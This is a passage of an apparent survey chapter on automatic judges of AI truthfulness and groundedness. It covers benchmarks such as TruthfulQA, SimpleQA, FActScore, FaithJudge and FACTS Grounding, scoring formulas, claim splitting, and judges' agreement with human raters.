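Truthfulness is often harder for a model to grade than helpfulness, although people tend to disagree less about it because those who look up the same fact usually find the same answer. A model judge can assess clarity and relevance from the answer alone, but it can't identify a wrong date unless it has learned the right one or can look it up. Judges of truthfulness are therefore most reliable when someone has already found the correct answer, and least reliable on long answers with many unchecked facts.

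### TruthfulQA's trained graders

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A model could get full marks for truthfulness by repeating that phrase, so a second score records whether the answer is informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

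People graded these answers by hand, and Lin and colleagues then trained two small versions of GPT-3 to imitate them, one for truth and one for informativeness. The truth grader learned from about 6,900 true and false reference answers and about 15,500 model answers with human verdicts. To test it, they left one family of models out of the training data at a time and compared the grader's verdicts on that family with the human ones. They give its accuracy as 90–96%, but the full results are more varied:

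| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained grader | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| BLEURT | 74% | 58% | 94% |
| ROUGE-1 | 72% | 55% | 92% |
| Calling every answer false | 62% | 42% | 88% |

The averages cover 19 combinations of model and prompt. ROUGE-1 is the single-word version of ROUGE, and BLEURT is a small model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. Under both metrics, an answer counted as true if it was closer to a true reference answer than to a false one. The trained grader's lead is large, but it had the advantage of training on human verdicts on other models' answers to the same 817 questions. The test therefore measures how well it grades new answers to familiar questions, which was its only intended use. The results are not evidence that it grades answers to new questions well.

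The truthfulness grader was also less accurate on long answers, and its lowest accuracy, 79.8%, came from a prompt that produced them. One answer began with a joke that the largest animal in Loch Ness is the monster, then correctly named the Atlantic salmon, but the grader marked it false. On the same set, the informativeness grader matched human labels 86.2% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that labeled every answer informative (87.0%).

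Nobody can run the original graders any more, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind them by February 2024. The Allen Institute for AI's *truthfulqa info judge llama2 7B* is one of two replacements built on an open model. Other researchers now prompt a general-purpose model instead. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) graded answers to all 817 questions with GPT-4o and a prompt from another benchmark, SimpleQA. That prompt should label "I have no comment" as not attempted, whereas the 2021 rule counts it as truthful, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

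### Short answers with a reference

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people found independently. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how a judge compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three labels:

- correct, if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it
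- incorrect, if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging
- not attempted, if the reference answer is missing or incomplete but nothing contradicts it

Their prompt explains the labels with examples that would be hard to grade by matching words. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, but adding a third child called Susan makes the answer incorrect. A response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other is labeled "not attempted".

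Wei and colleagues did no formal study of the judge, but they read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be right. The judge had therefore rejected under 2% of the person's correct answers, but these mistakes made up over a quarter of its rejections. As answers improve, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of its rejections, so small differences between very strong models are hard to trust.

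The check also found 28 questions that were ambiguous, had conflicting sources or had a second correct answer, so about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision listed among Google DeepMind's *Evals*, addresses incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics.

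FACTS Parametric, one of the benchmarks in the *FACTS Leaderboard*, adapts this scheme to 2,104 questions that people actually ask and that Wikipedia can answer. Cheng and colleagues added the label "unknown" for when the judge can't tell whether the response matches the reference and would otherwise have to guess. They found that this improved accuracy. They also average three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reduces random variation between runs but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. To check for such mistakes, they tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the tested models in the same order.

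### Scores that reward guessing or hedging

The labels still have to become a score, and the choice of formula decides which model looks more truthful. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. Then

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + i + n)
- attempted accuracy = c ÷ (c + i)
- F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n), the harmonic mean of the two

Results for four OpenAI models from 2025 show how far these can diverge. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in points. The incorrect share is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it may include a few "unknown" verdicts.

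| Model | Accuracy | Incorrect | Not attempted | Attempted accuracy | F | Accuracy minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 24.7 |
| o4 mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 21.6 | −48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 | −0.4 |

On accuracy, o3 beats GPT-5 by one right answer per 100 questions, but it answers almost everything and gives about ten more wrong answers. Accuracy treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Attempted accuracy counts only the questions a model answers, so a model can score 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

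The harmonic mean, F, still rewards a lot of guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a guess always raises the expected F if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the exact threshold is lower. If N is the number of questions, A the number attempted and c the number correct, F is 2c ÷ (N + A). One more guess with probability q of being right changes the expected F to (2c + 2q) ÷ (N + A + 1), which is an improvement whenever q is greater than F ÷ 2. GPT-5's F is 0.597, so it would raise its expected score by guessing on any question where it had more than a 30% chance of being right, even though most of those extra answers could be false.

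Wei and colleagues suggest a formula without this loophole: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if q, the chance of being correct, exceeds p ÷ (1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. GPT-5 beats o3 for any p above about 0.13, so o3 is the better choice only for a user who would accept nearly eight extra wrong answers to get one more correct one. Somebody has to choose p, and the right value is surely different for questions about drug doses than for pub quiz questions.

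### Judge's Verdict

Companies' questions are rarely as tidy as SimpleQA's. *Judge's Verdict* tests judges on answers about technical support, company documents and tables in PDFs, as well as standard reading questions. The judge still has a reference answer, but the answers it scores are longer and can get half marks. Han and colleagues had 54 models score the 1,994 answers that three experts had scored, and compared each model with the experts in two ways.

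They began with correlation, and 36 of the 54 judges reached the required 0.80. But a high correlation can hide constant harshness or leniency, so they added a test based on kappa, which they liken to a Turing test. It puts the model in a group with the three experts and calculates

z = (model's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other) ÷ standard deviation of the experts' kappas

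A judge with z between −1 and 1 agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Of the 54 judges, 23 were in this range and 4 were above it, so 27 passed. GPT-4o failed, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728, compared with 0.801 between experts.

The argument against relying on correlation is sound, but these results barely illustrate it. The 27 judges that passed are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same ones. Kappa adds a comparison with people here. GPT-4o has a seemingly good correlation of 0.818, but two experts agree with each other noticeably more than GPT-4o agrees with them. The pass mark is rough, because the experts' average and standard deviation come from only three pairs of people. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, although Qwen 2.5 32B passed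 with 0.753.

Bigger and newer models weren't reliably better judges. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.812, compared with 0.790 for Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, and 0.720 for the chat version of GPT-5. Gemma was one of four judges that agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than one person or side with the majority and miss legitimate disagreements. Either way, a good judge can replace a single expert on this task if someone supplies the reference answers.

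### Long answers

No reference answer can cover everything a biography might include, so the usual method is to split the text into short claims, find evidence for each one and label the claim as supported or not. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version, which checked each claim in model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to label, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

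If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, its precision is

P = S ÷ T

FActScore is the average precision over the prompts that a model answers. It ignores refusals and has no penalty for saying little. That matters because models tend to make more mistakes as they add detail. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To give credit for detail, later methods set a target of K supported claims and combine precision with a form of recall:

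- R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a model writes: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932. It links the city centre with the North Shore and carries trains and cars. Gustave Eiffel designed it." A judge might split this into five claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1932 | supported |
| It links the city centre with the North Shore | supported |
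| It carries trains | supported |
| It carries cars | supported |
| Gustave Eiffel designed it | not supported |

Precision is 4/5, or 0.8. With K = 8, recall is 4/8, or 0.5, and F1@8 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or 0.62. If the model had written only the first sentence, precision would be 1, but recall would be 1/8 and F1@8 would be 0.22. The longer answer therefore scores higher, despite its unsupported claim about Eiffel.

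The result depends heavily on K. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, which would give the paragraph a score of 0.08. Amatya and colleagues use 19 or 20, the typical number of claims in an earlier set of answers. No value of K suits both a request for a date and a request for a biography. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately, which seems better.

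### Agreement with people and cost

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they built automatic versions and compared the resulting FActScores with the human ones:

| Who checks the claims | InstructGPT's score | ChatGPT's score | PerplexityAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
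| Llama with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Coin flips | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The reported error of less than 2 points uses the best version for each model, and nobody knows in advance which version that will be. The Llama version was almost perfect on two models and about 10 points too low on the third. A small error on this test also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right, which a developer needs them to be when removing false claims from an answer. The coin flips are only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT, although their individual verdicts are worthless, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out.

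Zhao and colleagues tested verdicts on individual claims. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. They included SAFE, a 2024 method that uses Google instead of a single Wikipedia page. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, checks that the claim is relevant, runs five searches by default and then gives a verdict. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, tries a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim.

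| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did badly mainly because a person's Wikipedia page doesn't contain every true fact about them. The actor Lanny Flaherty's page doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, for example, though the film's own page does. BAFE's advantage over SAFE is more surprising, since BAFE searches less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting snippets. Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are also the ideal case for a method that starts with Wikipedia, so the ranking might not hold for other subjects.

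A newer method learns when to search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to group related claims, search only for groups that include a claim they are unsure of, and reuse what they find. Their training data was 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with the correct labels in view. The best version was based on Qwen3-8B. On FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, it compares with other judges as follows (the number of searches is an average that includes a second benchmark):

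| Judge | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B from memory | 54.3 | 89.7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 70.7 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 72.2 | 42.1% | 0 |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 74.1 | 35.9% | 3.1 |

Here FActScore and SAFE used GPT-4.1, and both had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 used in one pass without search. Searching helps only if the judge uses the results well, and with a hundred searches per answer it had many chances to make mistakes. Even the best judge in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The scores also leave out any claim whose wording didn't match one in the human list, so they partly reflect how each method splits the text into claims.

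### How the claims are split

Models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found only one that misstated the original. Another 13 were accurate but unclear on their own. A judge can't check a claim such as "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" unless it can tell which film is meant, so SAFE rewrites claims before searching.

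Deciding how finely to split is harder. A judge could divide the bridge's opening date into three claims, for the day, the month and the year. The paragraph would then have six supported claims out of seven, and its precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 with no change to the text. In *EAVer*, FActScore's claims scored only 31 out of 100 for overlap with the human list on FaStFact-Bench, compared with 74 for the best trained judge, apparently because older methods produce too many small or repeated claims.

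The method in *DeepFact* (2026) instead gives one verdict per sentence. To compare it with claim-based methods, the researchers counted a sentence as supported only if all its claims were. The bridge paragraph then scores two out of three, or 0.67. This removes the incentive to split sentences into many small claims, but a sentence with nine true facts and one false fact gets no credit. All three scores describe the same paragraph, so a precision score means little without the splitting rule.

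True claims that don't answer the question also count toward precision. If the model adds four facts about Australia to the bridge paragraph, precision rises to 8/9 and F1@8 to 0.94. SAFE's relevance check should catch such claims, but Zhao and colleagues dropped it because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in their answers. Amatya and colleagues, however, found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every training method whose models wrote long answers. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues studied ordinary GPT-4o, whereas Amatya and colleagues studied models trained to score well on factuality. One of those models put irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

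### Unreliable search results

A claim can lack support because it is false or because the search missed the evidence, and most of these methods label both cases "unsupported". Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that people had labelled unsupported. In seven, the evidence against the claim was mainly that Wikipedia didn't mention it, and in three the label was wrong. So these scores measure groundedness in whatever the search returned, and they measure truth only as far as that material is correct and complete.

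Search snippets can also mislead a judge about a fact that is easy to find. *EAVer* uses the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Pages on the subject mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so a judge can easily take the wrong year. One remedy is to retrieve longer passages, which FaStFact does, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

A truthfulness score depends partly on the source used to check the claims. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia to save money. The number of supported claims per answer still correlated strongly with the original (0.93), but the number of unsupported claims correlated less strongly (0.82). Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the judge or K affected scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. A developer can therefore make a model look more truthful without changing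 the model, and scores from different set-ups shouldn't be ranked on the same leaderboard.

### Judges that do not know the answer

Without evidence, a judge has to rely on memory, and it mostly errs by accepting claims it should reject. Working from memory, ChatGPT accepted so many false claims that it estimated InstructGPT's score at 82.1, nearly double the human figure. Giving it Wikipedia passages lowered the estimate to 47.6. Newer models have the same bias. From memory, Qwen3-8B accepted about 90% of unsupported claims on both of *EAVer*'s benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% on one and 69% on the other.

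False claims in model answers usually sound plausible, and a judge with no better information than the model has little reason to reject them. The risk of accepting a false claim is probably greatest when the judge and the model were trained on similar data, since they may then share the same misconceptions.

Letting the judge decide when to search saves money but depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In *EAVer*, the trained judge was right about 85.1% of the claims it had marked as high confidence, most of which it could settle without searching. Its accuracy was 80.4% on low-confidence claims and only 67.3% on medium-confidence ones, even though both trigger a search. The low-confidence claims often contained rare names or technical terms, which made the searches precise. The medium-confidence claims looked familiar, so the judge's searches were too broad and returned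 pages that didn't settle the question.

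## Models as checkers of groundedness

A groundedness judge only compares the answer with the supplied documents, so it doesn't have to know or look up any facts. Recent models can do this well on single claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people checked claims from AI search answers, and one of them found 46 unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash had accepted none of these, and GPT-5.2 had accepted one. The sample made Gemini look better, because Gemini had accepted only half of the claims in it and could have missed errors only in that half. Whole answers are harder to check, because a judge can miss one altered detail among twenty correct sentences.

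### Small classifiers

The judges that need the least compute are entailment classifiers, small models that only decide whether one text supports another. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, or HHEM, takes a source and a text to check, and returns a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Given the source "The capital of France is Berlin", it scores "The capital of France is Paris" at 0.01. That score is correct for groundedness because the source doesn't support the sentence, even though the sentence is true. The order of the texts matters. "I am in California" supports "I am in United States" with a score of 0.65, while the reverse scores 0.13. A score of 0.65 is low for an obviously valid inference, so a strict pass mark will reject some grounded answers.

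HHEM's open version needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and checks 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) in roughly 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. But it detected only 32% of the ungrounded summaries in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people had checked against their sources, so it offers little protection as a filter. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 detected 27%.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a classifier with 770 million parameters that checks one sentence against one document. If there are several documents, a sentence s passes if any single document D supports it:

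supported(s) = the largest M(D, s) over all documents D

Here M is 1 if the classifier finds support and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence that is supported only by two documents together therefore fails, unless the developer joins them into one.

MiniCheck's training data is designed to stop the classifier from merely looking for shared words. For the claim "the bridge opened in 1932", GPT-4 might write two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Work began in 1923" and "The bridge opened nine years later", then a document that contains both. It then rewrites the document without one of the sentences. The new version is very similar but no longer supports the claim. A second method deletes sentences from real documents. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an older entailment dataset.

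On 13,000 checks from ten human-labelled datasets, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7% and GPT-4's was 75.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good answers that a judge accepts and the share of bad answers that it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. The full set of checks cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Both scored only about 59% on one dataset of answers to expert-written questions. MiniCheck also gives no reasons, so a developer has to check smaller pieces of a sentence to find which detail failed.

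### Prompted judges

A general-purpose model can instead read the whole document, the question and the answer in one prompt. How well this works depends heavily on how the prompt divides up the task. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts on about 400 answers that people had labelled. Five of them gave these results with GPT-4o:

| What the prompt asks for | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
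|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 94% | 1% | 51.5 |
| A list of sentence verdicts, then an overall one | 87% | 3% | 55.4 |
| A separate run for each part of the answer | 65% | 10% | 63.1 |
| A label, a reason and a supporting quotation for each sentence | 32% | 17% | 69.7 |
| The same, then a second check against the quotation alone | 18% | 39% | 57.6 |

The fourth prompt tells the judge to give each sentence one of four labels: supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support (as with "Enjoy your fruit!"). It also tells the judge not to use outside knowledge unless it is trivial. The quotation probably helps because a judge can't easily quote evidence that isn't there. The second check is too strict, perhaps because a short quotation leaves out context that the sentence depends on.

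Splitting sentences further into single facts seems to add little. In *MiniCheck*, doing so raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and doubled the cost to $212.

### FaithJudge

People can also give the judge examples of errors in other summaries of the same document. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge called FaithJudge. Its prompt contains the source article, the summary to check, and other models' summaries of the article, in which people have marked the unsupported passages and labelled how serious they are. The judge then labels the new summary consistent or inconsistent.

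They tested it on FaithBench, which has ten models' summaries of each of 75 news and encyclopedia articles. For each summary, they gave the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, with their annotations. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries, and the average covers FaithBench and three other datasets.

| Judge | Parameters | Average of four datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
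| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, small version | 355 million | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck, later version | 7 billion | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the quotation prompt | undisclosed | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini with the quotation prompt | undisclosed | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini as FaithJudge | undisclosed | not available | 84.0% |

FaithBench is a deliberately hard test, built from articles on which automatic detectors disagreed. HHEM was one of those detectors, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the 15-point gain for o3-mini comes from the same model on the same summaries, so the annotations must explain most of it. FaithJudge still accepted 74 of 396 bad summaries (19%) and rejected 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

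Those figures exclude summaries that people labelled "benign" because they add something true that isn't in the article. The answer "1932" from the faulty bridge document would also count as benign. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries, although strict groundedness requires it to reject them all. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as bad, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for o3-mini with the quotation prompt.

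FaithJudge's ranking of ten models also matched the human labels better than the ranking on Vectara's HHEM leaderboard did. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and the leaderboard reversed 16. But people must first annotate several answers to every source. After that, each new answer needs only one run of the judge. This suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, but not a chatbot that gets new documents every day.

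*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, suggests that a rubric may help even more than annotated examples. Its developers added changes to a groundedness judge one at a time. A rubric for each question helped most, human-annotated examples and a better prompt also helped, and web search made little difference. The finished judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by 0.08 in kappa.

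### How FACTS Grounding scores a model

FACTS Grounding is the document-based part of Google's FACTS benchmarks. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The tasks are answering questions, summarizing and rewriting in fields such as finance, law and medicine, but none requires expert knowledge or mathematics.

A single claim without support in the document or the request fails the whole answer. If each sentence independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, 90% of five-sentence answers would pass but only 67% of twenty-sentence ones. This rule suits a user who will rely on everything in the answer. However, it penalizes models that write long answers, and it treats an answer with one unsupported claim the same as one that is mostly invented.

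Each judge's score is the share of answers it accepts, and the model's score is the average across judges. An answer that fails the separate check for serving the request counts as rejected by every judge. Suppose one judge accepts 80 of 100 answers and another accepts 70. If four answers are too vague to serve the request, and the first judge had accepted all four and the second had accepted three, their counts fall to 76 and 67, and the model's score falls from 75% to 71.5%.

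Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. For the second check, each judge compared the answer with a baseline answer and reported no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the request. Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer only if all three judges found major issues. Disqualifying these answers lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

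The check is weak. On 450 labelled answers, the published error rates imply that the three judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the answers that deserved disqualification. The paper doesn't say which type of error the rates measure, but the opposite reading would mean that most answers were disqualified. Because all three judges must agree, the check can't catch more of these answers than the most lenient judge, about a fifth. A model could therefore still gain by giving safe, thin answers, as long as they aren't obviously useless.

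### The validation of version 2

Version 2 keeps the requests but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using a slightly revised prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on the 320 human-rated answers described earlier. About four in five of these answers were grounded. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Accepts everything | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
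|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers accepted (of 252) | 252 | 210 | 183 |
| Ungrounded answers rejected (of 68) | 0 | 33 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 78.8% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| F1 on grounded answers | 88.1 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| F1 on ungrounded answers | 0 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Macro-F1 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 65.2 |

Both judges are less accurate than a rule that accepts every answer. A judge beats that rule only if more than half of its rejections are right, because rejecting an ungrounded answer adds a correct verdict and rejecting a grounded one loses one. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 answers, 33 rightly and 42 wrongly, so it gave nine fewer correct verdicts than the rule. GPT-5 rejected 115, 46 rightly and 69 wrongly, and gave 23 fewer.

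The judges are still much more useful than the rule, which can't distinguish between any two models. About 21% of random rejections would have been right, compared with 44% of Gemini's and 40% of GPT-5's. But a developer who used either judge to block ungrounded answers would block more grounded answers than ungrounded ones.

The strict claim rule makes this problem worse because errors add up across sentences, as they do with rubrics. A judge that wrongly rejected 1.5% of supported sentences would fail about 26% of fully grounded twenty-sentence answers, which is close to GPT-5's rate of 27%. A judge can therefore be good at checking single claims and still do badly on whole answers.

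Small changes in the prompt also matter. With version 1's prompt, GPT-5 accepted 49 of the 68 ungrounded answers and rejected only 18 grounded ones. With the revised prompt, it accepted 22 ungrounded answers and rejected 69 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt had almost the same macro-F1 as the chosen judges (64.9) and an accuracy of 80.0%, but it accepted 45 of the ungrounded answers. On a test of this size, macro-F1 gives little reason to prefer one of these judges over another, although they would score models very differently.

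Some disagreements between a model judge and a human labeller may come from human error. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one person labelled 30 parts of grounded answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had slightly strengthened a claim from its source, for example by dropping the word "most". On rereading, the person found three strengthened claims that Haiku had missed and three close paraphrases that they had wrongly marked as strengthened.

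### What these errors mean for rankings

The two judges would pass 70% of the 320 test answers on average, while people found 79% grounded. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, scores would range only from about 42 for a model that was never grounded to about 78 for one that always was, but the models would stay in the same order.

However, the judges' error rates can't be the same for every model. OpenAI's o4 mini scores 29.3, far below that floor of 42, and disqualification is unlikely to explain the difference. Its bad answers may contain more errors than those in the test, which would make them easier to catch. Different error rates can also change the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 74.2 to 69.0, but the judges could produce that gap by wrongly rejecting a few more of Gemini 3 Pro's good answers. The published error margins of about two points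 account for the limited number of requests but not for the judges' mistakes.

The top places are especially uncertain because the models ranked second and third are also the two judges, and the judges in version 1 scored their own answers about 3% higher on average. The leaderboard is better evidence for ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro above o4 mini on groundedness than for ranking it above Gemini 3 Pro.

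A judge can make many individual mistakes and still rank systems well if it makes similar mistakes for every system. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 85% of 2,203 claims about three cities, and their rankings of the system's configurations by error rate had a correlation of 0.96. The judge chose the more severe label in 65% of disagreements, so its error rates were too high, but it was about equally harsh on each configuration. Nobody has shown that the FACTS judges treat systems as evenly.

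### Answers with citations

Many systems now cite a source for each sentence, which lets a judge check the sentence against that source alone. Definitions of a good citation vary. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Its measure of claim coverage requires the cited sources to support every claim in the sentence. If the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and Gustave Eiffel designed it" cites a page that gives only the date, the citation is precise but the sentence fails on coverage.

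In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for judges of such answers, using about 16,000 answers from the 2025 round of TREC, an annual set of shared tests for search systems. Judges score the answers before anyone publishes the official results, so the judges' developers can't have trained on them. The benchmark then compares the judge's ranking of the systems with the official one. It can also insert misleading passages into the documents to test whether they fool the judge.

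One of its example judges, based on Llama 3.1, checks whether each citation's source supports the sentence. Its main score is the share of cited sentences whose citations all pass. If an answer has three cited sentences and one citation fails, the score is 2/3.

Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.465 with the official one, which means that the two rankings put about 73% of pairs of systems in the same order if there are no ties. The official scores came from another model judge, based on Llama 3.3, so the result isn't evidence of agreement with human raters. It does show that two judges from the same model family, with the same basic prompt, can put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Farzi and colleagues attribute the differences to the change of model and a different way of combining the verdicts.

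They also combined this groundedness score with a relevance score to predict an official score that covers both. Adding the citation check raised the correlation with the official score from 0.473 to 0.579 when Qwen 2.5 judged relevance, but lowered it from 0.539 to 0.532 when Llama 3.1 did.

### A university chatbot

Small systems in everyday use may be harder to judge than benchmarks suggest. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a chatbot that explains a university's rules for postponing exams and runs on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions for groundedness and correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 scored them the same way after reading the retrieved documents and three scored examples.

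| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| People's average score | 1.63 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4's average score | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| Kappa, GPT-5.4 with people | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.87 | 0.60 |

These kappas give partial credit for near misses. The groundedness figures cover only 39 answers because a filter blocked four hostile questions before they reached the model. GPT-5.4 gave a different groundedness score from the people's consensus on 11 of the 39 answers, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the average scores are almost identical. The people agreed closely with each other on the same answers, so an unclear question can't explain the low kappa.

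GPT-5.4 matched the consensus on correctness for only 18 of 43 answers, and its scores were too high on average. When Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with an uncompressed version of the same model, kappa rose to 0.46 on correctness but stayed at 0.39 on groundedness. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. The two versions also ran on different software, so compression may not be the only cause of the difference.

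Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, ranked seven candidate models for the chatbot in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but people had scored only one of the seven models, so nobody knows whether the ranking is right.

The average correctness score from human raters was 1.24 for the compressed model and 1.43 for the uncompressed one, while GPT-5.4 gave the two much closer scores. A university with a small budget that relied on GPT-5.4 as the judge would underestimate how much accuracy it lost by running the cheaper compressed model. Farinas and colleagues therefore recommend having human raters check compressed models.

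## Judges trained on their own labels

Human labels go out of date because they don't cover the mistakes that newer models make. Several methods therefore train a judge on labels that a model produces for itself. The obvious objection is that this is circular. If a model has wrongly learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, its verdicts will repeat the mistake however many it produces.

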